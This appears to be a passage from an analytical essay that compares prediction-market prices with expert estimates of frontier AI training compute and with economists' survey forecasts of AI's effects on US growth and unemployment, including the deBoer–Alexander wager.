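| Training compute (FLOP) | Price | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁴ | 2% | 2% |
| 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 4% |
| 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 12% | 16% |
| 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 15% | 31% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 33% | 64% |
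| 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 25% | 89% |
| Above 10²⁷ (five ranges) | 10% | 99% |

The median is the value with half the probability on each side. The cumulative probability reaches 31% at 3 × 10²⁵. The next range holds 33 points, and the median lies 19 points into it, or 58% of the way through. The ranges grow by multiplication, so the correct interpolation is logarithmic and gives a median of 3 × 10²⁵ × (10/3)^0.58, or about 6 × 10²⁵.

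The listed ranges skip from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, so a model that used 2 × 10²⁶ would have matched no answer. The gap is above the median and has little effect on it, unless traders who expected a result in the gap bought the range below instead. In that case, the median they expected was somewhat higher than the one implied by the market.

The best open model on that date was probably the Chinese company DeepSeek's May update of its R1 model, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B a close rival. Neither is among the models that Epoch AI estimated were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them on any one token. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 36 trillion training tokens for it, so its training took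 about 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

The traders' median was therefore at least six times too high, and more than twelve times too high if Qwen3 was the best model. They gave the range that probably won a 12% chance. Their median would have been about right for Meta, since Epoch estimates that Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek-R1 had already shown in January that a laboratory could come close to the leaders with a fraction of the compute. But the market had only five traders, and apparently nobody traded between Manifold's February snapshot and April, because the prices and volume were unchanged.

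### Waiting for somebody to publish a number

Epoch can do the same multiplication whenever a developer reveals the size of a model and its training data. Otherwise, it may know how many chips the developer used and for how long. For many closed models it has neither kind of information, so it estimates compute from test scores. For each test, its researchers fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute and read off the compute that would match the new model's score. Their estimate is the median across the tests.

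When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Manifold's ranges are often only about three times wide, so an error of 2.2 would put a typical model in the wrong range about two times in three. Epoch doesn't use the method on reasoning models, and it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 as above 10²⁵ without giving a number. Its figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵, is also uncertain, because a training cost close to Grok 4's would imply several times as much.

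Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* is hard to settle without a published compute figure. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. In November 2025 the market's creator decided that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model clearly to qualify, but said the market would not resolve until a credible report gave its compute. The market's listed closing date is in the year 9999. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Epoch does give a figure for that model, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but labels it speculative.

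Other creators specify how a market will resolve if the evidence is unclear. Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* is about whether a model would use more compute for fine-tuning than for pre-training before 2026. It allows an extra year for evidence and then resolves N/A if the answer is still unclear. Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)* is about whether the largest run as of the end of 2030 will have taken place in the United States, and it resolves NO if no credible evidence appears. Its 75% probability therefore understates how likely its 14 traders thought a US record was, because it also reflects the chance that a US record couldn't be proved.

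A forecast can also remain uncertain after its deadline. In March 2026, more than two months after the deadline, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* still put the chance that a public model had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 at 28%. By then they could bet only on whether someone would revise an estimate upwards and how the market's creator would respond.

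### Forecasts on other sites

The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research organization, has a question about the same amount of compute. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns a model of at least 10²⁷ FLOP published before 1 June 2027. That deadline is 17 months later than Manifold's, so forecasts on the question can't be fairly compared with Manifold's 28%. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the leading models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be enough for a YES.

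RAND's rules deal with missing data better than most of Manifold's. They use the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch's estimate, whatever confidence label Epoch gives it. If the estimate arrives late, the question resolves as of the day the model came out, and RAND doesn't score forecasts made after that day, so nobody gains by betting on the delay.

Metaculus has a question on how large the biggest training cluster will be by the end of various years, which is also the subject of Manifold's cluster markets. Another Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, is about the cost of a single run. A run costs much less than the machines it uses. If a $100 billion cluster lasts five years, for example, three months of its time costs about $5 billion. Forecasts on this second question therefore can't be compared with prices in the cluster markets.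 The most comparable Manifold market is the one on a $1 billion training run, which had no traders.

A second Metaculus question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), required an official finding. Thirty-one forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 passed that threshold in February 2025, but Metaculus annulled the question.

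## Unemployment and growth: traders against economists

Unlike training compute, unemployment and economic output have official figures published on a fixed schedule, so bets on them should be easier to settle, at least when the question depends only on the number. Some of Manifold's questions also require that AI caused the change, and no statistical agency reports whether it did.

### A wager on a normal economy

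In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, offered to bet Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten $5,000 that the US economy would stay basically normal for three years. He listed 17 measures with wide limits and said he would lose if any of them was outside its limits on 14 February 2029.

Alexander did not accept those terms. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he gave the early 2030s as his median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people). He thought effects this large might take a few years more, so he offered to make the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview with deBoer on 18 February, also reports a ten-year counteroffer and no agreement. Someone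 who expects AGI in the early 2030s has little reason to bet on upheaval by 2029, though deBoer saw the counteroffer as a retreat.

Manifold's users bet on the original terms anyway, in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* On 23 February, 182 traders gave a 61% chance that all 17 conditions would hold, up from 60% with 153 traders five days earlier.

A companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, has a separate price for each condition. The table shows some of its prices on 19 April, when it had 66 traders, and converts the three-year limits into steady annual rates. For example, GDP growth of 35% over three years is 10.5% a year (1.35^(1/3) − 1).

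| Condition | Chance that it holds | Limit as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% | −21% |
| Productivity grows no more than 20% in total, or 8% in any year | 78% | +6.3% |
| Real GDP stays between −30% and +35% | 86% | −11.2% to +10.5% |
| Professional and business services lose no more than 35% of jobs | 87% | −13.4% |
| The S&P 500 share index stays between −60% and +225% | 87% | −26% to +48% |
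| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% | – |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% | – |

These limits are far from recent levels. Productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, according to TBPN Digest, and three years at that rate would total only 8.3%. In a comment on a post by the economist Arnold Kling, deBoer explained that he had found it hard to set limits that some other catastrophe would not break, because unemployment had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

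### What 61% implies

If the 17 conditions were independent, the chance that all of them would hold would be the product of their prices, about 8%. An automated trader calculated 17% by assuming every price was 90%, then rightly dismissed the result because economic measures tend to move together.

DeBoer can win only if no occupational category loses half its jobs, so the price of the whole wager can't coherently exceed the 71% for that condition. Another automated trader put the wager's fair price at 85–90%, which would make sense only if the 71% was also much too low.

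The actual price of 61% is much closer to the upper limit than to 8%, which suggests that traders expected failures to come in clusters. The separate prices imply that 2.3 conditions will fail on average, but the joint price implies only a 39% chance that any will fail. If any do fail, the average number of failures is therefore about six (2.3 divided by 0.39), compared with 2.5 if the conditions were independent. Rapid automation of office work could cause such a cluster by cutting employment, wages and household incomes at once, and so could a war or a financial crisis.

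This inference is weaker because the prices come from different dates and partly from different people. The dates matter little, though, since the separate prices on Manifold on 8 March, two weeks after the joint price, were almost the same as in April.

Long-range pricing matters more, because it can leave remote risks overpriced. Suppose the 15 conditions priced at 85% or above each really had a 99% chance of holding. Even if they were independent, the probability that all 15 held would be 48%, and fairly weak shared causes could raise it to 61%.

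The third problem is that "occupational category" is ambiguous. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and into more than 800 detailed occupations. Employment in a major group is very unlikely to halve in three years. The chance that it halves in at least one detailed occupation is much higher, because there are hundreds of small ones, and one trader pointed to interpreters and translators as already vulnerable. Another trader assumed that deBoer meant the major groups, where the bureau's largest projected change from 2024 to 2034 is a 12.4% increase. A reader of deBoer's post suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. If traders in the two markets read the clause differently, the 71% and the 61% refer to different events, and the upper limit no longer applies.

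The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, independently gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, setting aside the category clause. The traders' price of 61% includes that clause. Dividing 61% by 71%, the chance that no category halves, gives an 86% chance that the other 16 conditions hold in that case, so Kling expected more disruption on those conditions than the traders did. He also thought that many or all of the limits would break within six to eight years.

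### A break in the trend

Alexander's own Manifold market on AI and the economy, *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*, covers US GDP, GDP per person, unemployment and productivity. It resolves YES only if at least one of them changes by clearly more than its ordinary year-to-year variation and most economists attribute the break directly to AI. Alexander will judge the consensus himself. He has said that a crash caused by a bursting AI bubble would not count. If AI is one of several causes, its contribution must be large enough to have been visible on its own.

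Bets recorded in the comments, apparently from around early 2025, moved the price between 38% and 44%. By 17 December 2025 it was 31%.

The case for YES is that any one of four measures is enough, and AI capable of most office work should move at least one of them. One trader, who called the question as good a definition of AGI as any, offered to bet Ṁ25,000 on YES at 50%.

The best argument for NO is timing. Agencies take months to collect and revise the figures, and economists may take much longer to separate AI's effect from those of interest rates or new laws. One trader concluded that the break would have to begin by mid-2027. Another recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A trader on the YES side conceded that AI could make unprecedented discoveries in 2027 and roughly double the stock market with little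 effect on GDP in 2028.

Given the timing objection, even 31% seems high. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 should still give this question a much lower probability than AGI itself, because AGI would have to spread through businesses, show up in the data and persuade most economists within months.

### Bets on mass unemployment

Manifold's *Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?* stood at 19% in April 2025, with 150 traders, and at 18% that December. For a YES resolution, AI must be directly responsible for at least three percentage points of the rate. Jobs lost in a recession count if AI then keeps them from coming back. The creator will wait at least six months after a spike for better data. Since the Second World War, US unemployment has reached 10% only around 1982, 2009 and 2020, and, as one commenter noted, new technology caused none of those peaks.

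A smaller Manifold market, *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase*, is about a rise of at least three points due to AI. U3 is the standard unemployment rate, while U6 also counts people who have given up looking and those who want full-time work but can only find part-time. For a rise to count, a poll must show that most economists, or at least the largest group of them, consider AI a major contributor. On 17 December 2025, the market's probabilities were 20% for 2025–2029 and 32% for 2030–2034, but it had only two traders.

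Those prices fit poorly with the larger market's. A three-point rise from about 4.5% would bring unemployment only to about 7.5%, so it should be much more likely than AI-caused unemployment above 10%. But traders gave the three-point rise a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2029, and AI-caused unemployment above 10% an 18% chance by the same date.

The deBoer prices are even stranger. In April 2026 traders gave an 11% chance that unemployment would be above 18% in February 2029. Given the 18% chance they put on AI-caused unemployment above 10%, this implies that a crisis that pushed unemployment past 10% would probably push it past 18% too. The markets have different dates, and the deBoer condition allows any cause, but neither difference makes that plausible.

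### What the economists expect

The best expert comparison comes from a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. It took participants about eight hours on average.

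The median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2025–2029 was about 2.5% in every group. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and most government and bank forecasts were close to 2%.

The researchers also described three possible levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. The table shows their median forecasts.

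| Measure | 2030, all scenarios | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all scenarios | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual labour productivity growth | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |

The "rapid" columns show what economists expect if a scenario they consider unlikely happens. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) led with those numbers, which could make the economists' forecasts seem much closer to those of Manifold's traders than they are.

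Even in the rapid scenario, the economists did not expect explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, lists their reasons: electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population slows growth. Some also noted that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth.

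### Comparing like with like

Economists' median growth forecasts can be compared with traders' medians, but not with the price of a yes/no question. A trader who gives a 14% chance to GDP leaving deBoer's range may still expect growth of 2.5%. That 14% can be compared with economists' estimates of the chance of similarly extreme outcomes.

Manifold offers little evidence about traders' median growth forecasts. One market listed in December 2025 had a 64% chance that AGI would cause US GDP, before adjusting for inflation, to at least double between 2025 and 2035. A price above 50% puts the traders' median above the threshold, here growth of 7.2% a year. With inflation of 2.5%, real growth would be about 4.6%, nearly twice the economists' median. It is unclear how many people had traded, so this is weak evidence that traders and economists disagree.

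Traders and economists differ more clearly on the chances of extreme outcomes. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts and found a 10% chance that growth would average more than 4.56% a year in 2025–2029. If GDP broke deBoer's upper limit, that average would exceed 7%, even with ordinary growth of 2.5% in the other two years. The economists must therefore have thought this much less than 10% likely. Manifold's traders saw a 14% chance that GDP would leave deBoer's range in either direction.

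The pooled forecasts for unemployment in 2030 have a median of about 5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Any distribution with that median and standard deviation gives at most about a 6% chance of unemployment above 18%, and one with an ordinary shape would give well under 1%. Traders put the chance at 11% for early 2029.

### Why the traders see more risk

Even if traders expect faster AI progress than the economists do, that alone can't explain the gap. If a trader were certain of the rapid scenario but otherwise accepted the economists' forecasts, the pooled 90th percentile for growth would rise to only 6.42% a year, still below the rate needed to break deBoer's limit. Traders must also believe that capable AI would change the economy much more than the economists think.

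The economists' disagreements follow the same pattern. In their GDP forecasts for 2030, different views of AI's economic effects account for 16.1% of the total variance, while different views of how fast AI will progress account for only 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that people may have pictured the scenarios differently, which would make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

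In a second survey, in February 2026, economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which forecasts AI's progress every month, gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Their median growth forecast was the same as in the main survey, at 2.5%, but their typical 90th-percentile forecast was 5%, up from 4%.

The traders may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI. People who work on AI are a rough check on this, and they expected 2.5% growth too. Their typical 90th percentile for 2030 was 4.4%, only slightly above the economists' 4%. Traders would have to be much more bullish than the AI professionals in the survey for enthusiasm to explain the gap. The survey's design may also have lowered the forecasts. It displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored respondents to the past.

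Question wording explains much of the joint deBoer price, because all 17 conditions must hold and one of them is ambiguous. Wording can't explain the 11% price for unemployment above 18%, because that question is clear and concerns a single number. Play-money pricing is the more likely cause. One trader said that betting early on the separate deBoer conditions had got them into Manifold's Platinum league. Traders can evidently profit within weeks when a long-range price moves, but only if others soon come to agree with them.

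Some people with real money at stake also take extreme growth seriously. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a wager from August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person would rise at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. The odds imply a 20% chance, so MacAskill's side presumably puts the probability higher and Moll's side lower. Nobody has to set money aside, and the payments rise with inflation, so the delay that distorts Manifold's long-range prices matters much less. Play money can't fully explain why some people think extreme growth is likely enough to bet on, although five people who chose to bet are not a representative sample.

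### What the early figures can settle

The US economy still looked ordinary in early 2026. In March the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wrote that unemployment had risen slowly since mid-2023, but that the share of people of prime working age with jobs was higher than at any time in the 2010s. In December 2025 Manifold traders had given a 36% chance that unemployment would pass 6% during 2026, which would require it to rise much faster.

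Smith put GDP growth in late 2025 at around 2.5%, the same as the survey's median. He called job growth terrible but productivity growth unusually high. Productivity rose 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%, so it is the most likely of Alexander's four measures to show a break.

Economists would still have to agree that AI caused it. Continuum Economics, a research firm, warned in 2026 that people could mistake a temporary boost from the AI construction boom for a lasting improvement. Researchers already have a similar dispute about jobs. One study reviewed by Karger and colleagues found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Another found a similar decline in Denmark, but no link to whether employers had adopted AI.

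A full year without a crisis would be weak evidence about the longer-range questions. Suppose the 18% chance of AI-caused unemployment above 10% was spread evenly over the four years from 2026 to 2029. A first year without it should lower the probability only to about 14%, and should lower it less if traders expected most of the danger near the end of that period. Unemployment can also rise quickly, as it did in 2020, when the rate went from 3.5% to nearly 15% in two months. DeBoer's unemployment limit applies on a single day in February 2029, so a rise shortly before then could still exceed it.
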